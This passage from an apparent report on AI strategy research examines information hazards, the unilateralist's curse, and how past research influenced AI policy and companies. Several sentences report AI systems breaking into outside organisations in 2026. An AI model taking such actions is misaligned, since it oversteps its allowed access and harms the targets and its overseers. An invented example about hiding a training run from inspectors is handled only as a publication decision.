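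Finally, a precise figure can rest on guesses. Plan A estimates that governments would fail to find 1.5 per cent of chips. If they missed 5 per cent, a secret project could have more than three times as much computing power, and the estimated 10 per cent chance that it would go undetected for long enough would probably be too low. Similarly, three of the five figures behind the verification grant's 0.18 of a point are invented. If each could be half or double the true value, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 1.4 points. If a rival grant scores 0.3, the foundation can't tell which is better until it has better evidence for at least one of the invented figures.

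## Publishing findings and getting them to decision makers

A finding that one strategy is better than another has no effect until someone who controls money, laws or computers acts on it. Findings reach these people by several routes, which differ in speed and in how much control the researcher keeps.

Direct advice is the quickest way to get findings to decision makers. A researcher briefs an official, a company executive or a grantmaker who is about to make a decision. The advice can fit that decision exactly and stay confidential, but it works only if the listener trusts the researcher, and it may go to waste when the listener changes jobs.

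Training takes much longer. A student who spends two years studying how to inspect data centres may be negotiating an inspection treaty a decade later, and by then will know a lot that was not in the thesis.

Researchers also influence decisions by giving a field its concepts. An official who has learned to think about counterfactuals will ask what would have happened without a programme, even if she has never read a paper on the subject. But a concept borrowed from another field can lead people to the wrong conclusions. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a case from February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds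 a flaw tells the software maker first and the public later. Critics who wanted an immediate release also borrowed their arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Those arguments suit software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. There is no such patch for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which criminals had already exploited by faking a chief executive's speech.

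Public argument reaches people who would never agree to a meeting. Amodei calls *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of AI, a possibly futile attempt to "jolt people awake". But a writer can't control who reads a public argument or what they conclude from it.

### Research as a product or as training

In 2020 Allan Dafoe contrasted two models of what makes research valuable. In the product model, a study is valuable because it answers its question, as with research on a COVID-19 vaccine. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from by-products of the work. Researchers learn the subject, bring in expertise from other disciplines, gain standing with officials, and recruit and train newcomers. Dafoe estimated that these by-products make up perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research and a smaller share, though still more than half, of the value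 of technical safety research.

His main example was international control of AI. He thought a plan written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, though its writers would learn a lot. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on Soviet–American bargaining, espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few officials. Anyone who wanted to help needed enough expertise to adapt to all this, and the trust of the people negotiating.

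The two models lead to different grants. For example, the foundation might want a study of data-centre inspections. A consultant would finish a good report in four months. A university group would take two years, train two doctoral students, and produce a report half as useful because it comes late. On the product model, the foundation should hire the consultant. If the consultant's report is worth 1 unit and the consultant trains nobody, the by-products of the university's project must be worth more than half a unit for it to be the better choice. Dafoe's 80 per cent would make them worth four times the university's report, or 2 units. The university's project would still be better if he had overestimated their value threefold.

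But the by-products have to arrive in time. If governments negotiate a treaty in 2028 and the students don't qualify until 2030, their training can't help with it, and the consultant is more useful. Dafoe himself thought the product model fits better once a problem is specific, urgent and in need of a written solution. More AI governance problems fit that description in 2026 than in 2020.

The two models also lead funders to choose topics and judge results differently. A funder who wants products picks the most important question, gets the answer to the person who needs it, and counts the grant as a failure if nobody uses it. A field builder may pay for a less important question because it attracts a good economist or a former diplomat, and will check where the researchers are working five years later. Researchers can mostly behave the same way under both models. Dafoe thought most of them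 would best build expertise and reputation by trying to produce good research.

He gave no measurements to support the 80 per cent, and he was running a group that trained junior researchers, so he had reason to rate training highly. The field-building model is also harder to test, because if nobody uses a report, the model's supporters can still say that the people who wrote it learned something. A funder who accepts the model should ask who learned what, and what they did with it.

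### How publication can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term for risks that arise from the spread of true information. Some come from data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others come from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a capable developer needs. Drawing attention to something already public can also be hazardous. A person who wants to cause harm has to search through many methods, and a report that ranks society's worst weaknesses shortens that search, especially if the ranking is accurate.

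Strategy researchers seldom handle dangerous data, but they routinely spread ideas and direct attention, which can also be dangerous. Rozendal and colleagues thought strategy research was less likely to do harm than direct action, because its recommendations are general and others have time to correct mistakes before anyone acts. This reasoning holds for mistakes, but not for correct ideas that a hostile reader can use.

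To persuade a government that superintelligence needs controls, a researcher has to show how powerful it would be. This is the most awkward hazard for the field, because that power also gives the government, and any rival that reads the report, a reason to build it first. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He kept quiet at first because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he told colleagues in case Germany was working on a bomb, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

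A country that is safely ahead of its rivals may end up worse off by hurrying. Bostrom points out that military secrets leak, perhaps faster when the gap between rivals is large, so the leader's extra effort may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Some readers of a report on superintelligence will remember only the part about power, but the report is probably less likely to start a race if it gives equal space to the danger that the builder loses control and describes something a government could do besides racing.

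Other findings do harm by removing useful doubt. A government's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project may deter partly because nobody knows how far the government would go in a crisis. A convincing study showing that the government would back down would weaken the threat. Researchers can also reveal a plan to people who want to block it, so Rozendal and colleagues advise against naming such opponents in public unless they already know about the plan.

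Poor research can do harm even if it reveals no dangerous information. If researchers exaggerate how uncertain everything is, careful companies and officials may hold back while careless ones take the lead. Bad papers also make good ones harder to find.

Warnings about AI risk can also provoke a backlash. Amodei believes that during the peak of public worry in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, writing in the language of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says the issue became politically polarised, and by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. He recommends sober language, open admission of uncertainty, and limited rules until there is evidence for stronger ones.

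Amodei offers this as an impression, and he runs a company that stronger rules would bind. Politicians also had other reasons to favour AI, such as investment and competition with China. Concern rose again after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which suggests that accidents affect opinion at least as much as the tone of the warnings. His advice on tone still seems sensible for researchers. Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of being taken for cranks themselves, and a field that sounds sensational will have more trouble recruiting them.

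Secrecy can also backfire. If someone discovers an attempt to hide an idea, they may conclude that the idea is valuable. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller. Insiders may also keep secrets for the status they can bring. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. When the danger comes from partial information, releasing more may help.

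### When the most optimistic person decides

A researcher who weighs these dangers alone can run into a statistical problem that Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, such as revealing a secret. Even if they are all unbiased and want the best for everybody, a secret that is harmful to reveal will come out if just one of them misjudges the harm, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

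Say that the true value of publishing a finding is −1, and that each person who holds it makes an estimate with a random error. The errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 per cent of such estimates come out above zero, so the chance *p* that one person wrongly favours publication is about 0.16. If *N* people hold the finding and each acts on their own estimate, then

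chance that somebody publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This comes to 29 per cent for two people, about 50 per cent for four and 82 per cent for ten. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because a single pessimist can block a finding that would do good. The table compares three rules for five people, assuming the useful finding has a value of +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful finding comes out | Chance that the useful finding comes out |
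|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | Almost 100% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | Almost 0% | 42% |

Voting works well both for holding back harmful findings and for publishing useful ones, but people can vote only if they know about one another, and discussing a finding may spread it. If they can't talk, each can require a higher estimate of the finding's value before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for findings that are equally likely to be good or bad. With two people, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. With four people, this threshold reduces the chance that a harmful finding is published from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, while a useful one is still published about 94 per cent of the time.

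*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse applies only to people who learn nothing from the silence of others. Your decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others would have published whenever they favoured it, their silence means they were all against it, which should outweigh your own favourable impression. But if everyone reasons like this and keeps quiet, you can no longer learn anything from their silence. One stable solution is for each person who favours publication to publish with a certain probability. If there are 15 people who are each right 75 per cent of the time, and publishing a bad paper is as bad as withholding a good one, that probability is about 15 per cent.

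By the same formulas, a harmful paper then gets published about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their own impression and 2 per cent under a majority vote. So even perfectly rational people would do much better to vote.

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. In a field as small as strategy research they often don't, so a vote among five researchers will correct fewer errors than the table shows. The vote may also be biased towards publication, because anyone who thought the subject too dangerous to study won't be among the people who hold the finding.

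Another objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule of deferring to the group might not have improved matters in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites that admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have usefully corrected scholars' past habit of deferring too much to authority. Today scientists win prizes for being first, and strategy researchers have the same incentive, which is a reason to take the curse seriously in this field even if it did some good in others.

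### The dispute over public strategy work

Rozendal and colleagues urged researchers in 2019 to write up their strategic ideas, even provisional ones, unless the ideas were hazardous. In a comment on their post, Wei Dai said he had heard that people at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI were already discussing strategy in private documents. He leaned towards starting a parallel public discussion, because groups that work in different ways have different blind spots. He noted that Bitcoin came out of informal online forums.

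Another commenter thought public strategy work probably did more harm than good, because good work would create information hazards and bad work would confuse people. He expected prudent funders to avoid funding it. A co-author of the post replied that more strategy research should be public than private, since a wider audience would improve the ideas, outsiders could learn enough to contribute, and people without connections could take part. He cited two public works that he thought had done good: the paper on the unilateralist's curse and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent.

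These examples show that good work doesn't have to be hazardous. The paper on the curse is most useful to people who are trying to be careful. The sceptic answered that a private process can produce good public results, and he doubted that any public discussion had led to Drexler's work. Another participant preferred several partly independent teams that learn from one another, and thought people could discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy in public.

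If openness helps, outsiders should find mistakes that insiders missed, as titotal did with the published model behind *AI 2027*. Experts should also respond to newcomers, but Wei Dai said his public posts on strategy had drawn little engagement from professionals. Someone suggested in reply that people at the large institutes already had colleagues who could give them quick feedback.

The sceptic predicted that public work would confuse readers, and some did take the year in the title of *AI 2027* more seriously than its model justified. His prediction about hazards is much harder to check, because reckless readers don't announce where they got their ideas. Another commenter, who worried about attention hazards, declined to discuss details in public for that reason. Private successes are just as hard to see. One participant asked how anyone could tell that a private strategy group had succeeded,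 and saw few organisations doing so well that they must have had such a group.

There is therefore better evidence that publishing brings criticism and causes confusion than that it creates hazards, though the missing evidence may be a poor guide to how common hazards are. Drafting in private and publishing the result would get some outside criticism with less confusion. It would also shut out people without connections, whom Wei Dai wanted to include, unless the authors invited some of them to read drafts.

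### Deciding whether to publish, to whom and in what detail

Most strategy findings contain nothing anyone could misuse, and the foundation should publish those by default. It needs a procedure for findings that could be misused. For example, its verification researchers might discover how to hide a large training run from inspectors who monitor the electricity use of data centres.

1. Name the decision the finding could change and the people who will make it. Here they are the engineers who design the inspections and the diplomats who negotiate the treaty.
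2. Ask who could misuse it and whether they would discover it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication helps most those who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it. A leading AI power could probably work out this trick, while a smaller country might need the paper.
3. Ask whether anyone can fix the problem, how much the fix would cost, and whether inspectors would adopt it.
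4. Divide the finding into its conclusion, the evidence and the instructions, and choose an audience for each.
5. Consult several people, including some from outside the field, and describe the finding to them in general terms. Follow the majority, and give nobody a veto.
6. Write down the reasons for any secrecy and a date for reconsidering it.

Rough numbers help with the third and fourth steps. The inspections fail if a cheating government knows the trick and the inspectors haven't fixed the problem it exploits. In this invented example, the inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of fixing an easy problem if the foundation says nothing, 65 per cent if it tells them privately and 70 per cent if it publishes. For a hard problem, the chances are 5, 10 and 15 per cent.

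| What the foundation does | Chance that the cheat knows the trick | Chance that inspections fail, if the fix is easy | Chance that inspections fail, if the fix is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 60% | 48% | 57% |
| Tells the inspectors | 65% | 23% | 59% |
| Publishes everything | 90% | 27% | 77% |

Telling anyone is much better than silence if the fix is easy, but full publication is clearly the worst choice if the fix is hard. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that many misuses of AI are hard to fix because they exploit social habits instead of software, and they tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of cases. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publishing, so a bad score in such a table isn't enough to decide against publishing.

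Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because they expect another to, the finding comes out even though all ten would have preferred to keep it quiet. But a group that holds back alone may lose the credit without stopping publication, so it should contact the other groups if it can find them.

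The table also leaves out a benefit particular to strategy research. Even if nobody can fix the problem, diplomats who know about it can refuse to sign a treaty that depends on monitoring electricity. The foundation should therefore tell the engineers everything and the diplomats only the conclusion. It could then publish a short statement that electricity monitoring is not enough by itself, and withhold the instructions until the engineers have a second method. The statement would give a cheat some idea where to look, but that is probably a smaller danger than a treaty whose inspections don't work.

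## What past strategy research changed

Almost every claim that strategy research has changed something can be doubted, because the change may have had other causes. If a future treaty on AI does not rely on electricity monitoring, the foundation's verification researchers will probably believe that their warning made the difference, and they may be right. But the negotiators could also have heard of the problem from their own engineers, or rejected the method because it cost too much.

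### How to trace influence

A funder can test such a claim in five steps.

1. Find the earliest text that contains the idea. Officials may have got it from someone who published it long before the researcher did.
2. Trace the path from the text to the decision, with names and dates. The path may be a citation, a briefing or a researcher who took a government job.
3. Note who says the research mattered, when they said it and what they gain by saying so.
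4. Ask what would have happened without the research.
5. Ask whether the change was good.

In the second step, a match in detail is much better evidence than a match in general outline. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that officials used a certain report, then finds the same unusual number in the report and the officials' rule. If such a match would occur 60 per cent of the time when officials had used the report and 10 per cent of the time when they hadn't, the chance rises to 60 per cent. If the report and the rule agree only that powerful AI needs oversight, the figures might be 90 and 60 per cent, and the chance would rise only to 27 per cent.

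In the fourth step, people often forget that research may only make a decision happen sooner. If a rule does one unit of good a year, and officials would have adopted it two years later anyway, the research is worth two units, however long the rule lasts.

### Two precedents from nuclear technology

People often cite Leo Szilard as someone who foresaw the danger of nuclear technology and acted in time to reduce the risk. Katja Grace checked this story in a 72-page case study, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions.

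Szilard correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but his actions had mixed results. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, which is puzzling because a patent normally makes an invention public. Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy about this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. She concluded that Szilard may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent achieved neither.

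Szilard had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to Grace, that paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. His efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

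Szilard's best-known action was persuading Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939. Grace found that the letter led to an advisory committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. In the usual account, which Physics World gives, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but tracing the bomb back to the letter through the committee would give Szilard too much credit or blame.

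MIRI wanted lessons for AI and had reason to prefer a clear success for early action, so the mixed result is easier to believe. However, MIRI says that nobody independently checked the conclusions.

The second precedent is a study of reactor accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team worked through long chains of smaller failures and found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Critics said the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

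Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this kind of accident. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio in 1977. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the company didn't get new instructions to the operators in time.

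After the accident, the commission made much more use of Rasmussen's methods. Someone judging the study in 1978 would have called it a failure, but ten years later they would have called it influential. The finding about small leaks could have helped the people in the control room, and it had been available for more than three years, but regulators acted on it only after the accident.

### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

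Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014, but its ideas were circulating earlier. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute handed out an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke at the same conference about his new company, DeepMind.

Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. Early the next year Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also repeated the book's argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal could kill everyone without being malevolent. Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

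On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a project to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest future. They announced OpenAI that December.

These documents are good evidence that the book influenced Altman's beliefs, because he wrote the blog post before the decision and years before anyone sued him. But they don't show that OpenAI would not have existed without the book. Altman later said in an interview, repeated in Fortune (2025), that people had been afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. If he remembers correctly, he may have wanted to build AGI before he read Bostrom. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched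 the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces Altman's interest in AGI partly to Thiel, who complained that technology was stagnating and talked with Altman about DeepMind's progress.

Musk gave another explanation in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to machines (Fortune, 2026). He also complained that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel with Page to 2013, which would mean Musk was alarmed about Google a year before the book came out. *The New York Times* places it at Musk's birthday party in 2015, after Altman had already proposed the project.

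Altman also wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's harshest critics, so Altman may have been teasing him.

The trial did little to settle any of this. Musk was asking for tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI said the suit was meant to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks (ABC News), so the lawyers had little reason to ask witnesses what they had read. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned the company's duties as a charity, so it doesn't show who inspired the company.

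OpenAI's founders accepted Bostrom's warning more readily than his strategy. At the launch, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman wanted the technology to be freely available. Scott Alexander quoted both in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post that criticised the plan within a week of the announcement. Bostrom's 2017 analysis leaned against openness over the long term because it makes races closer.

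### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Yudkowsky later wrote that OpenAI's launch had trashed humanity's chances of survival. If he is right, and if warnings about AI helped cause the launch, the best-known piece of strategy research may have made the problem worse.

The charge covers more than one company. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first funder. Salon (2024) accuses Jaan Tallinn of fuelling the race he fears may lead to extinction.

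| Company | Link to people who warned about AI | Why it might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Yudkowsky helped its founders reach Thiel, and Tallinn invested early | The founders already aimed to build AGI and could have found other investors |
| OpenAI (2015) | Altman and Musk had read Bostrom, and Altman credits Yudkowsky | Altman wanted an AGI effort in 2014, and Musk feared Google |
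| Anthropic (2021) | Former OpenAI staff worried about safety founded it, and Tallinn invested | OpenAI and DeepMind were already competing |

AI would have advanced even without these companies. AlexNet showed in 2012 how well neural networks could recognise images, and Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. But OpenAI trained larger models early, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google and others to hurry.

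Here is a rough calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the warnings raised the chance that something like OpenAI would exist from 60 to 90 per cent, and that such a company brought superintelligence forward by a year. The warnings then brought superintelligence forward by an average of 0.3 years, or about four months. If an extra year of preparation would reduce existential risk by 1 percentage point, losing 0.3 years raises the risk by 0.3 points. The warnings did more good than harm only if their other effects, such as the growth of safety research, reduced the risk by more than that.

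Defenders add that these companies' leaders at least take the danger seriously. Ethics Unwrapped records that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Without them, defenders argue, a company that had never considered the danger might be in the lead. Critics reply that the same leaders kept racing after signing. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but only after their own systems had broken into other organisations. A less worried company might also have paused after such an embarrassment.

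The charge that warnings about superintelligence sped up AI development is plausible for OpenAI and weaker for AI as a whole. The people who gave those warnings helped ambitious founders find funding, one another and reasons to build AI. Nobody has shown that they advanced the technology by more than a year or two, but Altman's own statements are evidence that they had some effect.

### Toby Ord and the United Nations

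Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in March 2020. According to Sandberg, Ord gave the office of the UN Secretary-General advice about future generations and existential risk, and also helped with the Human Development Report that the UN published in 2020. Britain's prime minister quoted the book in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

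In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General published *Our Common Agenda*. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (Moorhouse and Balwit, 2021) lists the report's proposals, including a Futures Lab to assess long-term effects, a Special Envoy for future generations, a new role for the Trusteeship Council (a UN body that once oversaw territories on their way to independence) and a Declaration on Future Generations. Member states adopted a declaration of that name in 2024.

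The terms "existential risk" and "long-termism" in the 2021 report suggest the influence of Ord's circle, since the second was hardly used outside effective altruism at the time. Its proposals for institutions are much older. Hungary had appointed an ombudsman for future generations by 2008, an earlier Secretary-General's report suggested a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013, and Wales passed a law in 2015 to create a post similar to Hungary's. Without Ord, the UN would probably still have discussed future generations, but with less attention to extinction.

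The evidence that Ord advised the office comes from his own institute, which had an incentive to publicize it. Moorhouse and Balwit wrote for the effective altruism movement and were pleased to see its language at the UN. It is hard to say whether the change did any good. The declaration is not binding, and no government is known to have changed its AI policy because of it.

### Computing power as a point of control

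Strategists became interested in chips because governments can track them much more easily than algorithms. Much of the early work on chips came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET recommended restricting China's access to chipmaking machines, so that it would have to keep buying advanced chips from democracies. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chipmaking machines and the most powerful AI chips.

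The research is connected to the rules through the people involved. Sandberg names Flynn as an early member of the Future of Humanity Institute's governance programme and Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, as an alumnus of the institute. Matheny took a senior technology post in the White House in 2021, and Khan also went to work there. Their jobs put them in a position to influence the rules, but the discussions that produced the rules are not public.

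The government had also begun restricting China's access to chips before CSET existed. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers, and by 2019 it was pressing the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2020 it cut off the telecommunications company Huawei from chips made with American technology. When officials announced the 2022 rules, they talked about Chinese weapons and surveillance and said little about superintelligence. Some controls would very likely have come without any strategy research, perhaps later or with a different scope.

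The rules also went beyond what Khan and Flynn had recommended. Khan and Flynn wanted China to stay dependent on imported chips, but a ban on the best ones gives it a strong reason to make its own. Strategists disagree about whether the controls were good. The controls may have held back Chinese developers and kept most advanced chips in places where they could be counted under a treaty. But they also made the rivalry more bitter, which could make it harder to get both governments to agree to one.

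The evidence is better for thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold regulators might set. That October, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

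The matching number makes it more likely that officials used the research. It isn't proof, because 10^26 was also the first power of ten above the compute used to train the largest models of the time, and two groups could have chosen it separately. Some of Anderljung's co-authors worked for AI companies, and those companies could have suggested the number to the White House. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this influence on US federal policy lasted 15 months.

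### Capability thresholds and the pause pledge

Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards once their systems can do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues at other organisations proposed that developers test for such capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training and release. ARC Evals, which later became METR, developed a fuller scheme called a responsible scaling policy.

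Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and in it thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired its approach. The policy's levels were loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so the idea of matching safeguards to danger is much older than AI strategy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set their own thresholds.

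This case has the clearest link between research and a decision, because Anthropic named its source when it made the decision. Anthropic benefited from looking careful, but it could have done so without crediting an outside group.

Governments were also pressing companies for safety commitments. The White House obtained voluntary ones from several companies in July 2023, and Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. The companies would therefore have published something even without ARC Evals, but their policies would probably have contained fewer specific thresholds and might not have included a promise to stop.

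The thresholds have affected behaviour at least once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security and its safeguards against weapons-related misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported.

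The original pledge lasted 29 months and never caused an announced pause. A critic could say it mostly helped Anthropic's reputation while the promise was easy to keep. But the safeguards of 2025 were real and cost money, and other companies' policies have outlived the pledge. The research had a lasting effect on what companies test and protect, but its effect on what they promised to give up was temporary.

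### From digital minds to welfare work at Anthropic

Philosophers asked about the moral status of machines long before anyone worked on AI strategy. In 1964 Hilary Putnam discussed whether robots might one day deserve civil rights. The Future of Humanity Institute began studying the subject when few others were. In 2006 Bostrom asked whether running the same conscious program twice would produce twice as much experience, and concluded that the answer depends on how the copies are implemented. He and Carl Shulman later considered how society should treat digital minds that might benefit far more than people do from the same resources.

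The institute then started a programme on digital minds under the philosopher Robert Long. In 2023 Long, Patrick Butlin and colleagues published a method for checking AI systems against the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness. The following year *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Long, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and others, urged companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies. Kyle Fish, a co-author, had by then joined Anthropic to work on the welfare of its models.

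Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025 and cited that report. In August it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Research rarely leads to action this directly, and it did here because a person who helped write the recommendation went to work at the company that carried it out.

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Other companies might also have treated the question of AI sentience as an embarrassment if respected researchers had not already developed a way to study it. But many of Anthropic's staff had read the same philosophers and might have started the work without Fish.

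Letting the models leave a few conversations does very little harm if they feel nothing, and it may do some good if they can suffer. A less obvious harm is that users may come to believe their chatbot has feelings because the company acts as though it might. Anthropic could also profit from that belief, which is a reason for outside researchers to do some of the assessments.

### Officials who read AI 2027

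In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped.

Two months later, the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In the scenario, the race with China leads people to trust AI systems that later kill them, so its authors almost certainly didn't want this response. Vance may have read it as a warning about China as much as about AI, or he may have been worried but unable to change the policy. In either case, his interview is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but no evidence that it changed a decision there.

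### Did the 2026 calls to slow down come from strategy research?

By September 2026 senior people at the leading companies were asking for AI development to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments might accept catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind.

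Those fears closely resemble the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013. Several of the people involved had known the three researchers' circle for years and had certainly come across their ideas. Altman had read Bostrom, Hassabis had spoken at the institute's conference in 2011, and Amodei co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that came out of a workshop the institute organised.

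The match is only in general outline, however. Anyone who runs a company with fast rivals can see that slowing down alone is costly without reading a model of it. The calls also became much louder after AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer. Without those incidents, the executives would have known the same arguments but probably kept quiet, as most of them had since the open letters of 2023.

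Strategy research may have had more effect on the remedy. Amodei and Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators after groups such as METR had spent years developing ways to test AI systems independently. But the companies did not adopt anything as specific as Plan A's inspections of data centres, partly because a real slowdown would be costly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

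As with Rasmussen's study, accidents led new people to read an old analysis. It is too early to know whether these readers will do more than the commission did before Three Mile Island.

### The Future of Humanity Institute's account of itself

Several of these cases lead back to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and much of the evidence comes from its own retrospective. Sandberg, who worked there for most of its 19 years, lists its successes as building up neglected fields, writing about subjects before they became fashionable and training people who went on to other organisations. On its farewell page, the institute similarly claims that its research "helped change our conversation about the future". In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough also calls it influential and credits it with introducing the world to the concept of existential risk.

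Sandberg writes that his account will be biased and incomplete, and that outside associates did most of the field-building on many topics. He also gives an example of influence that went wrong. Two researchers on a related Oxford programme estimated that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs, and he says people widely cited and misunderstood the figure.

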